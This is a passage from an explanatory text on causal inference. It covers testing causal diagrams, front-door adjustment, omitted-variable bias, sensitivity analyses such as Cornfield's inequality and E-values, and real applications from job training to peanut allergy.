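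Andrew Gelman doubts that there are independences to find. In a comment under his review, *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie*, he writes that in the problems he has seen "everything is connected to everything else". If he is right, the true diagram joins every pair of variables, and an algorithm with unlimited data would correctly leave every link undirected. With a limited sample, the same algorithm would miss the weaker links and use their apparent absence to direct the others. An analyst with data on 400 people would often miss a correlation of 0.05, while one with data on 40,000 would almost always find it, so the two could publish different diagrams of the same population.

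Gelman's objection is strongest for surveys of attitudes, income and health, where most things plausibly affect one another a little. It is weaker where someone has deliberately made variables independent, as when coin tosses made the two invitations independent. Simulations cannot show which case is more typical, because whoever writes the simulation decides which arrows are missing and whether effects nearly cancel, so answering that question requires real data for which experiments have already established the causes.

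### Testing a diagram instead of discovering it

Testing an existing diagram requires less from the data than deriving one. The chain from education through skill to salary implies that education and salary are unrelated among equally skilled people. If graduates earn more than equally skilled people without degrees, education may affect salary directly, a hidden cause may affect both skill and salary, or skill may be poorly measured.

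Refuting a diagram in this way requires the Markov assumption but not faithfulness. Confirming one is harder because, if the independence holds, the fork and the reversed chain also pass the test, as would a diagram whose extra effects happen to cancel.

Some diagrams imply no ordinary independences but still restrict the data through what statisticians call Verma constraints. For example, the napkin formula for the clinic's letters must give the same answer whether z is "letter" or "no letter". If the two answers had differed by more than chance could explain, the clinic would have had evidence against its diagram.

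The front-door diagram has no testable implications of either kind if the investigator has measured only its three variables. Bhattacharya and Nabi (2022), in *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints*, show that a fourth can help. In their example, A is smoking, M is hypertension and Y is coronary heart disease, and a hidden factor affects smoking and heart disease. The fourth variable Z, which they call an anchor, is a previous history of hypertension. It affects smoking and current hypertension but has no direct effect on heart disease. The diagram then implies that

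Σ_a P(a|z) P(y|z,a,m)

is the same for every value of z. This is the rate of heart disease that people with history z would have if somebody set their hypertension to m. Setting hypertension removes the arrow from history to hypertension, and the only remaining path from history to heart disease has a collider at smoking.

Some invented figures show how the test works. The rates of heart disease below are for people who currently have hypertension, and the smoking shares are for everyone with the same history:

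| | Share who smoke | Heart disease, smokers | Heart disease, nonsmokers | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 50% | 42% | 18% | 30% |
| History | 20% | 50% | 25% | 30% |

Among both smokers and nonsmokers, people with a history have more heart disease, but the weighted averages agree, as the diagram requires. The averages for people without hypertension would also have to agree. If smoking also added ten points to the risk directly, which would violate the front-door criterion, the averages would become 35% and 32%. With enough data, the test would detect the violation.

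Bhattacharya and Nabi prove that if the constraint holds, the effect of smoking is identifiable by the front-door formula or a generalization of it. The proof needs three assumptions:

- Hypertension does lie on a causal path from smoking to heart disease.
- History is not a consequence of smoking. It is associated with smoking, and also with heart disease among people with the same smoking and hypertension status.
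- A stronger form of faithfulness holds, which excludes coincidences in Verma constraints as well as in ordinary independences.

The third is again the hardest to defend. If smoking directly adds ten points and a history of hypertension directly adds three, both averages are 35%. The diagram passes the test, but the front-door formula leaves out smoking's direct harm. A failed test is also ambiguous. If only history has a direct effect, the averages differ, but the front-door formula is still correct when the investigator applies it within each level of history.

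Bhattacharya and Nabi propose two versions of the test for real samples, both of which reuse the statistical models that an investigator would need anyway to estimate the effect. A pass means only that the test found no difference. Detecting the gap between 35% and 32% would take several thousand patients with hypertension, so a diagram that wrongly leaves out the direct effect of smoking would often pass in a small study.

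## How errors in the model carry into the answer

A wrong diagram can pass every available test, so an investigator also needs to know how much a mistake in it would change the answer. In linear models, a simple formula often gives the size of the error. The answer can also be wrong when every arrow is right, if researchers measured a variable badly, fitted the wrong curve or had no untreated patients comparable to the treated ones.

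### Leaving out a confounder

Suppose weekly earnings Y depend on weeks of job training X and on a motivation score Z:

Y = βX + γZ + e

where e is uncorrelated with X and Z. An analyst without motivation scores regresses Y on X alone. The slope of that regression is Cov(X,Y)/Var(X). Taking the covariance of each side with X and dividing by Var(X) gives

slope = β + γδ, where δ = Cov(X,Z)/Var(X)

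The error is γδ, where γ is the difference in earnings associated with one more point of motivation among people with equal training, and δ is the difference in motivation associated with one more week of training. If γ is $20 and δ is 0.3, the slope is $6 too high, and an effect of $4 a week is estimated as $10. Econometricians call this the omitted-variable bias formula and statisticians call it Cochran's formula, according to *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022). The formula still holds when the analyst has adjusted for other variables, provided she subtracts from X, Y and Z whatever those variables predict linearly.

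*Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) points out that the formula holds whether or not the equation has a causal meaning. It gives the difference between two regressions, and only causal assumptions can show which is wrong. If Z is a confounder that blocks the only back-door path, the longer regression is right. If Z is a collider, the shorter one may be right, and γδ is then the error from including Z.

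The error shrinks steadily as the confounder's links weaken, so omitting a weak confounder does little harm. But adjusting for the wrong variable can increase the error, because δ has Var(X) in its denominator. Suppose half the variance in training comes from a lottery for places, which is unrelated to motivation. Adjusting for the lottery result removes that half of the variance but leaves the covariance between training and motivation unchanged, so the error doubles from $6 to $12.

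Gelman recommends imagining a controlled experiment and then adjusting for pre-treatment differences between the groups. In the comments on one of his blog posts, a reader brought up instruments like this lottery. Gelman denied that his advice meant putting instruments into a regression as predictors. Pearl then sided with the reader, adding that without a diagram an analyst can't tell an instrument from the differences that need adjustment, and that she couldn't detect the mistake from the data.

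Using the lottery properly, as an instrument, can also magnify errors. In the earlier example, winning raised the share of people who trained by 50 points and the share with jobs by five, which gave an effect of ten points. If winning had also raised employment by one point through some route other than training, the estimate would be two points too high. If winning had raised the share who trained by only five points, the same one-point effect would make the estimate 20 points too high.

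### Wrong arrows in a front-door model

The front-door method assumes that treatment affects the outcome only through the intermediate variable M. To see what happens when this is false, add a direct effect d to the linear model:

M = aX + e

Y = bM + dX + V

As before, V includes the hidden confounder and may be correlated with X, while e is independent of both X and V. The true effect of X is now ab + d. The two front-door regressions still give a and b, because the direct effect changes only the coefficient of X in the second regression. The front-door answer is therefore ab, which is wrong by d. An analyst cannot detect this error from the data, because the coefficient of X in the second regression mixes d with the confounding.

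The raw slope equals ab + d + c, where d is the direct effect and c = Cov(X,V)/Var(X) is the bias from confounding, so its error is c. The front-door answer is closer to the truth only if d is smaller than c in absolute value. If a treatment works by several routes and the confounding is mild, the raw comparison is more accurate.

The front-door number can still be useful when there is a direct effect. Breum and colleagues describe results showing that, under other assumptions, it measures the part of the effect that passes through M. More exactly, it gives the average outcome if everyone kept their actual treatment but their M took the value it would have under a chosen treatment. This still requires that nothing unmeasured confounds M.

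The second kind of wrong arrow runs from the hidden cause to the intermediate variable. Take the model

X = 0.6U + e₁

M = 0.5X + 0.3U + e₂

Y = 0.4M + 0.5U + e₃

where U and X have a variance of 1, e₂ has a variance of 0.6, and U and the e terms are independent of one another. The true effect of X on Y is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20. An analyst who doesn't know about the arrow from U to M would calculate the front-door answer as follows:

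1. The regression of M on X gives 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.68 instead of 0.5.
2. Subtracting 0.68X from M leaves 0.3(U − 0.6X) + e₂. This remainder has a variance of 0.3² × 0.64 + 0.6 = 0.658 and a covariance with U of 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.192.
3. By the omitted-variable formula, the coefficient of M in the second regression is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.192/0.658 = 0.546 instead of 0.4.
4. The product is 0.68 × 0.546, or about 0.37.

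The raw slope is 0.4 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.57, so the front-door method has removed a little over half of the bias. But this depends on how much M varies for reasons unrelated to X and U:

| Variance of e₂ | True effect | Raw slope | Front-door answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Both rows have the same arrows and coefficients. In the second row, M has little independent variation, so the second regression relies more on the part of M that comes from the hidden cause. As a result, the front-door answer is worse than the raw one.

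### Errors that remain when the diagram is right

An analyst can adjust for the right confounder and still get a biased answer if she has only a poor measurement of it. Suppose the treatment X and the confounder C each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of r, and researchers record W, which is C plus unrelated noise. The reliability k is the share of W's variance that comes from C. If the outcome is βX + γC + e, the bias without adjustment is γr. With W in the regression, C is still an omitted variable, and its δ is the coefficient of X in a regression of C on X and W:

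δ = r(1 − k) / (1 − kr²)

Adjusting for a noisy measurement of a confounder leaves the fraction (1 − k)/(1 − kr²) of the original bias, where r is the correlation between the treatment and the confounder and k is the reliability of the measurement. With a correlation of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.8, 25% of the bias remains. If the correlation is 0.9, 57% remains, because the treatment then predicts much of the variation in the confounder that the measurement misses.

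Editors of medical journals described a hypothetical study of exercise and lung cancer and wrote that controlling for smoking would close the back-door path. In his post, Gelman objected that it would do so only if the researchers measured smoking very well. Smoking has such a large effect on lung cancer that a modest error in measuring it could swamp any effect of exercise.

Misreported smoking can make exercise appear to prevent lung cancer even when it has no effect. Suppose 10% of smokers and 1% of nonsmokers get lung cancer, whether or not they exercise. Suppose also that 20% of people who exercise smoke, compared with 40% of those who don't, and that one smoker in ten in each group claims not to smoke. Among every 100 people who exercise, 82 then say they don't smoke, including two who do, and the cancer rate among those 82 is 1.22%. Among every 100 people who don't exercise, 64 say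 they don't smoke, including four who do, and their rate is 1.56%. Exercise therefore appears to cut the risk among self-declared nonsmokers by 22%.

Even if everyone answered honestly, a yes-or-no question about smoking would be a problem because it doesn't record how much each person smokes. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, reports that evidence in the 1950s put smokers' risk of lung cancer at about nine times that of nonsmokers, and heavy smokers' risk at 60 times. If smokers who exercise smoke less than other smokers, comparing the two groups would again make exercise appear to have a benefit it doesn't have.

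An investigator can represent this problem in a diagram by drawing smoking and reported smoking as separate variables, with an arrow from the first to the second. In that diagram, conditioning on reported smoking leaves the back-door path through smoking open. The editors' diagram was right about smoking, but an analyst would be wrong to treat reported smoking as actual smoking.

Adjustment can also fail because the analyst fits the wrong curve. Suppose a health service has equal numbers of patients aged 10, 45 and 80. Flu puts 10% of the 10- and 80-year-olds in hospital, and 2% of the 45-year-olds. Doctors give a tablet that has no effect to 80% of the 10- and 80-year-olds and 20% of the 45-year-olds. The hospital rate is 9.1% among people who took the tablet and 4.7% among the rest. Since age has no linear correlation with either the tablet or hospital admission, a regression that includes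 age as a straight line still wrongly estimates that the tablet raises the hospital rate by 4.4 points. Comparing people of the same age gives the correct estimate of zero.

That comparison needs treated and untreated people at every age. If the doctors in the hospital example had treated all 500 severe cases, a regression with one term for treatment and another for severity would still produce an estimate, but only by assuming that treatment helps severe cases exactly as much as mild ones, which no record could confirm. The front-door formula also needs overlap in the intermediate variable, such as smokers without tar and nonsmokers with it. Estimates also become less reliable when there is very little overlap, especially with methods that weight people by the inverse of their probability of treatment, because a treated patient who had a 1% chance of treatment counts as 100 patients.

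Errors from small samples are easier to see than errors in the model, because the analyst can report a confidence interval. For the 1,000 hospital patients, the 95% interval around the ten-point gain runs from about 4 to 16 points. With 100,000 patients it would run from about 9.4 to 10.6. But suppose an unmeasured confounder accounts for five of the ten points, so that the true effect is five points. The wider interval includes the true effect, but the narrower one doesn't. In *sensemakr*, a guide to their software, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett make the general point that bias matters more than sampling error in large samples, because only sampling error shrinks as the sample grows.

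### What doubly robust estimators protect against

An analyst can estimate the adjustment formula by modelling either how recovery depends on treatment and severity or how treatment depends on severity. Doubly robust estimators use both models and are right in large samples if either one is. To estimate the recovery rate if everyone were treated, the analyst averages this quantity over all patients:

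m(Z) + X(Y − m(Z)) / p(Z)

Here m(Z) is the recovery rate that the first model predicts with treatment, and p(Z) is the second model's probability of treatment. X is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, so the second term uses the treated patients' actual outcomes to correct the prediction. For the hospital, where the right answer is 70%, the results are:

| Recovery model | Treatment model | Estimate |
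|---|---|---|
| Right (90% mild, 50% severe) | Wrong (50% for everyone) | 70% |
| Wrong (58% for everyone) | Right (20% mild, 80% severe) | 70% |
| Wrong (58% for everyone) | Wrong (50% for everyone) | 58% |

In the second row, a prediction of 58% is 32 recoveries too low among the 100 treated mild cases and 32 too high among the 400 treated severe cases. Dividing by 0.2 and 0.8 turns these errors into 160 too low and 40 too high. The net correction adds 120 recoveries per 1,000 patients, or 12 percentage points.

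A hospital that never recorded severity stays in the third row, because neither model can include it. Double robustness protects against one badly fitted model, but not against a missing confounder, a collider among the adjustment variables, a badly measured variable or a lack of overlap. Breum and colleagues build estimators with a similar property for the front-door formula. These estimators also let the analyst fit the component models by machine learning, but the analyst still has to assume that the front-door conditions hold.

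### Cornfield's inequality and the E-value

An investigator who doubts that the diagram includes every confounder can ask how strong a missing one would have to be to change the conclusion. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. Cornfield and his colleagues used it in 1959 to answer Fisher's suggestion that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer.

Suppose Fisher was right and smoking does nothing. Let s₁ and s₀ be the shares of smokers and nonsmokers who carry the gene, and p₁ and p₀ the cancer risks of carriers and noncarriers. The ratio of the smokers' risk to the nonsmokers' is then

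RR = [s₁p₁ + (1 − s₁)p₀] / [s₀p₁ + (1 − s₀)p₀]

In *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, Leppälä (2023) gives a short proof of Cornfield's result from an ancient inequality: when a, b, c and d are positive, (a + c)/(b + d) lies between a/b and c/d. Pairing the corresponding terms in the numerator and denominator of RR gives the fractions s₁/s₀ and (1 − s₁)/(1 − s₀), so RR lies between them. If smokers carry the gene more often, s₁/s₀ is the larger fraction, and RR can be no larger than it. James Schlesselman showed that RR can also be no larger than p₁/p₀.

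Smokers had about nine times the nonsmokers' risk of lung cancer, so a gene that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. For heavy smokers the ratio is 60, so even if all of them carried the gene, at most one nonsmoker in 60 could. *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) quotes the conclusion of Cornfield's group that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

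*A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) adds an allowance for chance. A study that began in 1959 matched 36,975 men who smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day with men who had never smoked regularly. The smokers died of lung cancer 9.17 times as often, with a 95% interval from 5.04 to 18.28. Even at the bottom of that interval, the gene would have to be five times as common among smokers to explain the difference.

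Cornfield's condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a gene nine times as common among smokers would also need an enormous effect on cancer. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combine the two requirements. Let A be the largest ratio by which any level of the hidden factor is more common among the exposed, and B the largest ratio by which the factor changes the risk of the outcome. Then

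true ratio ≥ observed ratio ÷ [AB / (A + B − 1)]

The quantity in square brackets is never larger than A or B. This limits how much confounding could come from the gene variants on chromosome 15 that researchers later found to affect both smoking and lung cancer. Zhang and Small report an odds ratio of 1.7 for two copies of the variant at a fixed level of smoking. Because lung cancer is rare, the risk ratio is nearly the same, so confounding by the variant could account for a factor of at most about 1.7. Smoking would still multiply the death rate by more than five.

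To summarize the result in one number, set A and B both equal to E and ask when they could explain the whole association. This gives E²/(2E − 1) = RR, and hence

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For an unmeasured confounder to explain an association away, at least one of its two risk ratios, with the exposure or with the outcome, would have to be as large as the E-value. For smoking, the E-value is about 17.8, or 9.6 for the lower end of the confidence interval.

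"Without assumptions" in the paper's title refers to the inequality, which holds for any number of hidden confounders of any kind. Ding and VanderWeele acknowledge that choosing particular values for A and B is an assumption. An investigator who concludes that no confounder is that strong therefore relies on knowledge of the subject.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland, John Ioannidis and Charles Poole have criticised the E-value, and Tyler VanderWeele answered them in *Are Greenland, Ioannidis and Poole opposed to the Cornfield conditions?* (2021). The E-value depends only on the risk ratio, so two studies with the same ratio get the same E-value, even if one adjusted for every known confounder and the other for none. It also covers only confounding, not badly measured exposures or biased selection of patients.

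Whether an E-value is large depends on how strong the plausible confounders are. *Causality or confounding?* describes a meta-analysis in which women who took antidepressants had 1.41 times the usual risk of miscarriage, for an E-value of 2.17. Alcohol use had stronger associations than that with both antidepressant use and miscarriage, so the researchers concluded that it could explain the result. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, a commentary VanderWeele co-wrote, recommends that researchers compare the E-value with known associations in this way, discuss specific confounders, and report the E-value for the confidence interval as well as the estimate. These rules would prevent the worst misuse, but the E-value still means little without an argument about the subject.

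Zhang and Small's other examples show why. The third column below gives what hidden factors would have to account for before the confidence interval included no effect:

| Study | Association (95% interval) | Hidden factors would need to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Caffeine in pregnancy and low birth weight | 2.3 times the risk (1.1 to 5.2) | 1.1 times the risk |
| Death of a spouse or child in a crash and depression years later | 21 points (6 to 41) | 6 points |
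| Vitamin C and survival with terminal cancer | 160 days (100 to 220) | 100 days |

The caffeine result was fragile, and a later trial in which pregnant coffee drinkers switched to decaffeinated coffee found no effect on low birth weight. The crash result also had a fairly small margin, but Zhang and Small consider it causal. The study included only drivers who were not responsible for the crash, and being hit by another driver is close to random.

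The vitamin C result had the largest margin and was wrong. Patients who took the vitamin lived for about 210 days and the others for about 50, a ratio of 4.2. Ding and VanderWeele's extension of their method to outcomes of this kind would give an E-value of nearly 8. But Cameron and Pauling had not adjusted for the stage of the disease. A critic at the National Cancer Institute also found evidence that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminally ill much earlier than the others, which by itself would make their survival look longer.

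### Measuring strength by explained variation

The omitted-variable formula is hard to use directly for sensitivity analysis, because nobody knows the natural units of an unmeasured variable. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore rewrite it in terms of shares of variation. Let R²_X be the share of the remaining variance in treatment that the hidden confounder explains once the analyst has adjusted for the measured variables. Let R²_Y be the corresponding share for the outcome, after adjusting for treatment as well. The size of the bias is then

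standard error × √(degrees of freedom) × √(R²_Y × R²_X / (1 − R²_X))

The first two terms come from an ordinary regression table. The formula is exact for a single linear confounder and gives an upper limit for several acting together, even if their effects are non-linear.

Their main example is a survey of 1,276 refugees from Darfur, in western Sudan, who were in their villages during attacks in 2003 and 2004. People injured in the attacks scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace than those who were not, after adjustment for village, sex and other characteristics. The researcher argued that violence within a village was largely indiscriminate, except that attackers targeted women for sexual violence. A sceptic might reply that bombs fell more often on village centres, where people may have held different views.

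Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value summarizes how strong such a confounder would have to be, and here it is 13.9%. A confounder that explained 13.9% of the remaining variance in both injury and attitudes would reduce the estimate to zero, and one that explained less of both could not. A confounder that explained 7.6% of both would be enough to make the estimate statistically insignificant. If hidden confounders explained all the remaining variance in attitudes, they would need to explain only 2.2% of the variance in injury to reduce the estimate to zero. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) likens the robustness value to the E-value, because with both measures a confounder that has a weaker link to either the treatment or the outcome needs a stronger link to the other.

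The researcher can judge whether 13.9% is a lot by comparing the hidden confounder with a measured variable. A confounder as strong as sex would lower the estimate from 0.097 to 0.075, and one three times as strong would lower it to 0.03. The comparison with village is less reassuring, because a confounder with a tenth of village's explanatory power would lower the estimate to 0.02, and one with a fifth would reverse its sign. Cinelli and colleagues think that even such a fraction is unlikely, because village explains most of the differences in both violence and attitudes. The conclusion therefore still depends on the claim that attackers did not choose their victims within villages, but the calculation shows how far that claim could be wrong before the result disappears.

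Assuming that a hidden confounder has the same R² values as a measured one can seriously understate the bias, because adjusting for treatment distorts the measured variable's association with the outcome. Cinelli and Hazlett derive limits that account for this distortion.

They also report that 64 papers in three leading political science journals in 2017 clearly described a strategy for identifying a causal effect without a randomized experiment. Only four of those papers included a formal sensitivity analysis.

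### Bounds with no assumption about confounding

The economist Charles Manski showed how much an investigator can learn without limiting the strength of confounding at all. In the treatment table, 290 of 500 treated patients and 360 of 500 untreated patients recovered. If everyone had been treated, the 290 would still have recovered, along with anywhere from none to all of the 500 untreated patients. The recovery rate would therefore be between 29% and 79%. By the same reasoning, it would be between 36% and 86% if nobody had been treated. The effect of treatment must then lie between

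0.29 − 0.86 = −0.57 and 0.79 − 0.36 = +0.43

For an outcome with two values, such a range is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero. Adding more patients or recording severity would not narrow it. The range must contain both the ten-point gain and the 14-point loss, because each is the right answer under some diagram.

Further assumptions narrow the range. If treatment never prevents anyone from recovering, the effect is between 0 and +43 points. An alternative assumption is that doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so the treated group would recover no more often than the untreated group if both were treated or both went untreated. The effect is then between −14 and +43 points, where −14 is the raw difference in recovery rates between the groups. An investigator may find one of these assumptions easier to defend than the claim that severity is the only confounder.

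Bounds can be informative when combined with other assumptions. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes research on right heart catheterization, a diagnostic procedure, in intensive care patients. Earlier studies that assumed no unmeasured confounding had found that the procedure increased deaths within 30 days. Researchers who used bounds and an instrumental variable, and allowed for any amount of confounding between the procedure and death, found that the procedure either had no effect or prevented deaths.

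### Which limits are peculiar to diagrams

Most of these errors affect every method of causal inference from observational data. An economist who assumes ignorability, a statistician who writes a two-world model and an epidemiologist who draws a diagram will all get the same wrong answer if they fit the same regression and leave out the same confounder. Bad measurement, fitted curves of the wrong shape, missing comparison groups and small samples also cause problems for all three. A randomized trial removes confounding of the assigned treatment and provides both treated and untreated patients, but it still needs enough patients and accurate records of their outcomes.

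*Challenges in Statistics* (Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025) describes excessive confidence in identifying assumptions as a recurring cause of failure in causal inference. Its example is researchers who assume, without enough justification or sensitivity analysis, that they have measured every relevant confounder. This criticism applies to potential outcomes as much as to causal diagrams.

One limit of the diagrams themselves is that their arrows have no size, sign or shape, as the arguments over the smoking gene and monotonicity showed. Cornfield's argument requires the size of the association, and some of the narrower bounds require its direction. Aronow and Sävje observe that sensitivity analysis falls outside Pearl's division between analysing a known diagram and discovering an unknown one, because it neither assumes the whole causal structure nor tries to find it. They also complain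 that *The Book of Why* trivializes estimation, although estimating effects well under Pearl's model requires further statistical assumptions.

This limit applies to the diagram and the calculus, not to structural causal models in general. The front-door errors above came from a structural model with numbers in its equations. Some researchers have proposed marking an arrow with a plus sign when the effect is never negative, which would let a diagram express monotonicity.

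Sensitivity analysis has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't show which variables belong in the regression. Cinelli and Hazlett assume that the measured variables and the hidden confounder together satisfy the back-door criterion. In the earlier vitamin supplement example, adjusting for a doctor's visit made a useless supplement look beneficial by opening a path between worry and illness. An analyst who calculated an E-value for that result would start looking for a missing confounder, but she could get the right answer by leaving out the doctor's visit.

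## How the methods have fared in real studies

A randomized trial of the same treatment can show how wrong an observational estimate was, which a sensitivity analysis cannot do. Researchers have compared estimates that adjust for measured variables with trial results for dozens of drugs and hundreds of advertising campaigns. They have applied the front-door method only a handful of times, and few of those applications have a trial to compare with.

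### Job training and the people who never turned up

Most front-door studies in the social sciences study people who choose something and then may or may not receive it. The best-tested case is a US job training programme for people on low incomes. The treatment X is signing up, the intermediate variable M is attending the training, and the outcome Y is earnings over the next 18 months. In *Front-door Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, Glynn and Kashin compared front-door estimates with a randomized trial of the programme. The trial's 18-month results appeared in the U.S. Department of Labor's *The National JTPA Study* (1993).

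Nobody could attend without signing up, which makes the front-door formula much simpler. With E for an average, the estimated effect of signing up, among those who did, is

E(Y|X=1) − Σ_m P(m|X=0) E(Y|X=1,m)

Everyone with X = 0 also has M = 0, so the sum reduces to the average earnings of the no-shows, and the effect is

E(Y|X=1) − E(Y|X=1,M=0) = P(M=1|X=1) × [E(Y|X=1,M=1) − E(Y|X=1,M=0)]

Among adult men, 42.7% of those who signed up never enrolled. If the men who enrolled had earned $13,000 and the no-shows $12,000 (invented figures), the effect of signing up would be the share who enrolled times the difference in earnings, or 0.573 × $1,000 = $573. The calculation uses only men who signed up.

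When applied to job training, front-door adjustment requires that signing up had no effect on the earnings of the no-shows, and that the no-shows were otherwise comparable to the men who came. The second assumption is doubtful, because men who turn up are probably more disciplined and would earn more even without the training. Glynn and Kashin accept in *Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment With Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) that the front-door assumptions fail for job training, but argue that the method can still be useful.

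The trial supports them. For adult men, the front-door estimate was slightly too high, as they had predicted, but lay inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. Subtracting the two groups' pre-training difference in earnings moved the estimate a little closer to the trial's.

For men who were or had been married, the study also used ordinary adjustment, with eligible men who had not signed up as the comparison group. Adjusting for combinations of age, race and location gave estimates that were too low, and adding earlier earnings made them too high. The front-door estimates hardly changed with the choice of variables and were closer to the trial's result every time. This is probably because the no-shows had wanted training and qualified for it, so they resembled the trainees more than men who had never applied did.

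Glynn and Kashin also used single men to correct the estimate for married men. Earlier research suggested that training helped single men less, so the difference between single trainees and single no-shows should be mostly bias. Subtracting it from the married men's difference removes the bias and probably some of the real effect too, so the result is a lower bound. The uncorrected front-door estimate is an upper bound, and the trial's result lay between the two.

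This evidence comes from one programme, and its trial is an imperfect benchmark. Heckman and Smith examined how sensitive the trial's estimates were to extreme earnings, the way earnings were measured, dropouts, and control group members who found similar training elsewhere. If many controls found such training, the trial measured the benefit of this programme over its alternatives, not the benefit of training over no training.

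A second application, to early in-person voting in Florida, has no trial to compare it with. Glynn and Kashin took people who had voted early in 2006 and asked whether the option of voting early raised their turnout in 2008. Here M is voting early in 2008. Everyone who votes early has voted, while the comparison group includes everyone who stayed home, so the simple front-door estimate cannot be negative. To remove this bias, they subtracted a rescaled estimate for people who had voted by absentee ballot in 2006 and presumably would have voted in 2008 with or without the early option.

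"Front-Door Difference-in-Differences Estimators", by Glynn and Kashin, reports some evidence of a small increase in turnout from early voting, whereas an earlier comparison between states had found a decrease. Glynn and Kashin acknowledge that the exclusion restriction fails. Early voting may shorten the queues on election day, which would raise turnout among people who never vote early, or lead campaigns to put less effort into election day, which would lower it. Their estimate relies on such errors cancelling out.

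### Shared rides and tips

In *The Paper of How*, Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024) set out to provide an application in which the method's assumptions hold, as its critics had asked. They used records of 95.7 million Uber and Lyft rides in Chicago in 2019. Riders could authorize sharing for a lower fare, and an algorithm then looked for a second passenger going the same way. It found one for 70% of the rides authorized for sharing.

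Riders tipped on 20.4% of ordinary rides and 8.7% of rides open to sharing. Drivers might conclude that sharing costs them tips, but people who look for cheap rides may also be people who seldom tip. No record of a rider's thrift exists, so adjustment can't settle the matter. In the front-door analysis, X is authorizing a shared ride, M is actually sharing it, and Y is tipping. Both regressions compare rides between the same two areas of the city in the same two-hour period, and hold the fare constant:

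| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Authorizing sharing raises the chance of sharing | 67.7 points |
| Sharing lowers the chance of a tip | 1.15 points |
| Front-door effect of authorizing on tipping | −0.8 points |
| Ordinary regression of tipping on authorizing | −6.3 points |

On this reading, nearly nine-tenths of the gap reflects differences between riders who choose shared rides and those who don't. The results for tip size are similar, with a reduction of 5.5% in the ordinary regression and 0.6% by the front-door method. The estimates apply only to riders who authorize sharing, because the others never share a ride.

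The assumption that nothing confounds M is more believable here than in most studies. An algorithm determined who shared, using the time, the route and the supply of cars, and the regressions control for time and place in great detail. Because the investigator largely knows the algorithm's inputs, the study partly answers Imbens's objection that nothing in a front-door study guarantees that the intermediate variable is unconfounded.

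The exclusion restriction is less plausible, because authorizing a shared ride also lowers the fare, and people tip less on lower fares. Bellemare and colleagues argue that riders see both prices before they choose, so the fare is a cause of the choice, not a consequence. But the data contain only the fare each rider paid, which depends on the choice. They concede that this could bias the estimate, though they expect the bias to be very small, and their broad conclusion holds when they leave the fare out.

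The front-door estimate of 0.8 percentage points is best understood as the effect of authorizing a shared ride at a given fare. In the study's regression, each extra dollar of fare is associated with a chance of tipping about half a percentage point higher. If that relationship is causal and authorizing saves a rider $2, the discount alone would lower the chance of a tip by about one point, which is more than the whole front-door effect.

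The method would also attribute any other direct effect of authorizing to the riders' character. With so many rides, the standard error is about 0.02 points, so sampling error hardly matters. But no experiment tested whether the remaining 5.5 points are confounding.

### Strokes, pain and smoking

Breum and colleagues describe two medical applications that had appeared shortly before. Piccininni and colleagues (2023) studied stroke patients for whom a dispatcher had sent a mobile stroke unit, an ambulance equipped to diagnose strokes and give clot-dissolving drugs on the spot. Only some of the patients received the unit's care. Nobody had recorded how crews decided whether to wait for the unit, which ruled out back-door adjustment. The intermediate variable was the time from dispatch to the clot-dissolving drug, and the outcome was how well patients functioned three months later.

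The formula then measures only the benefit of speed, and misses any benefit from the unit's staff choosing a more suitable hospital or managing blood pressure. Another concern is that patients with unmistakable symptoms may get the drug sooner and also differ in their chances of recovery.

Inoue and colleagues (2022) used the formula to study the effect of chronic pain on death from any cause through opioid prescriptions, the intermediate variable. Pain could shorten lives in other ways, for example by keeping people inactive, so it would be unwise to read the result as the total effect of pain. Even the narrower reading requires assuming that the measured variables capture how ill people are. This is hard to defend because doctors prescribe opioids to people with advanced cancer and other grave illnesses, who are more likely to die whatever they are prescribed.

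Bhattacharya and Nabi tested their front-door diagram for smoking, hypertension and heart disease on data from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town for decades. They also adjusted for age, sex, body mass index and past heart disease. The diagram passed the test with a p-value of 0.5. According to the front-door formula, smoking raised the risk of heart disease by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 2.1.

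Passing the test is poor evidence for the diagram. Smoking causes heart disease not only by raising blood pressure but also by damaging the lining of the arteries and making blood clot more easily. The test may have had too little power to detect these other routes, or errors elsewhere in the diagram may have hidden their effects. In simulated samples of 5,000, the average error in the estimated effect was 0.04 when the test correctly passed a diagram and 0.28 when it wrongly passed one.

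### Peanuts, with a trial in the background

The newest application uses data from a trial that George Du Toit and colleagues reported in 2015. They randomly assigned 640 infants at high risk of peanut allergy to eat peanuts regularly or avoid them until age five. Not every family followed its instructions, and the reasons are mostly unknown. Breum and colleagues therefore set the random assignment aside and analysed what the children actually ate, using their front-door estimators for treatments that change over time.

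In each period between visits, the treatment was eating more than three grams of peanut a week, as reported by the families. The intermediate variables were three kinds of peanut-specific antibody in the blood at 12, 30 and 60 months, and the outcome was an allergic reaction to peanut in a supervised test at 60 months. The analysis adjusted for sex, age, a skin-prick test and antibody levels at the start. The preferred estimator showed that eating peanuts throughout reduced the risk of allergy by 7.8 percentage points (95% interval 5.3 to 10.2), and a second estimator gave 8.1 points.

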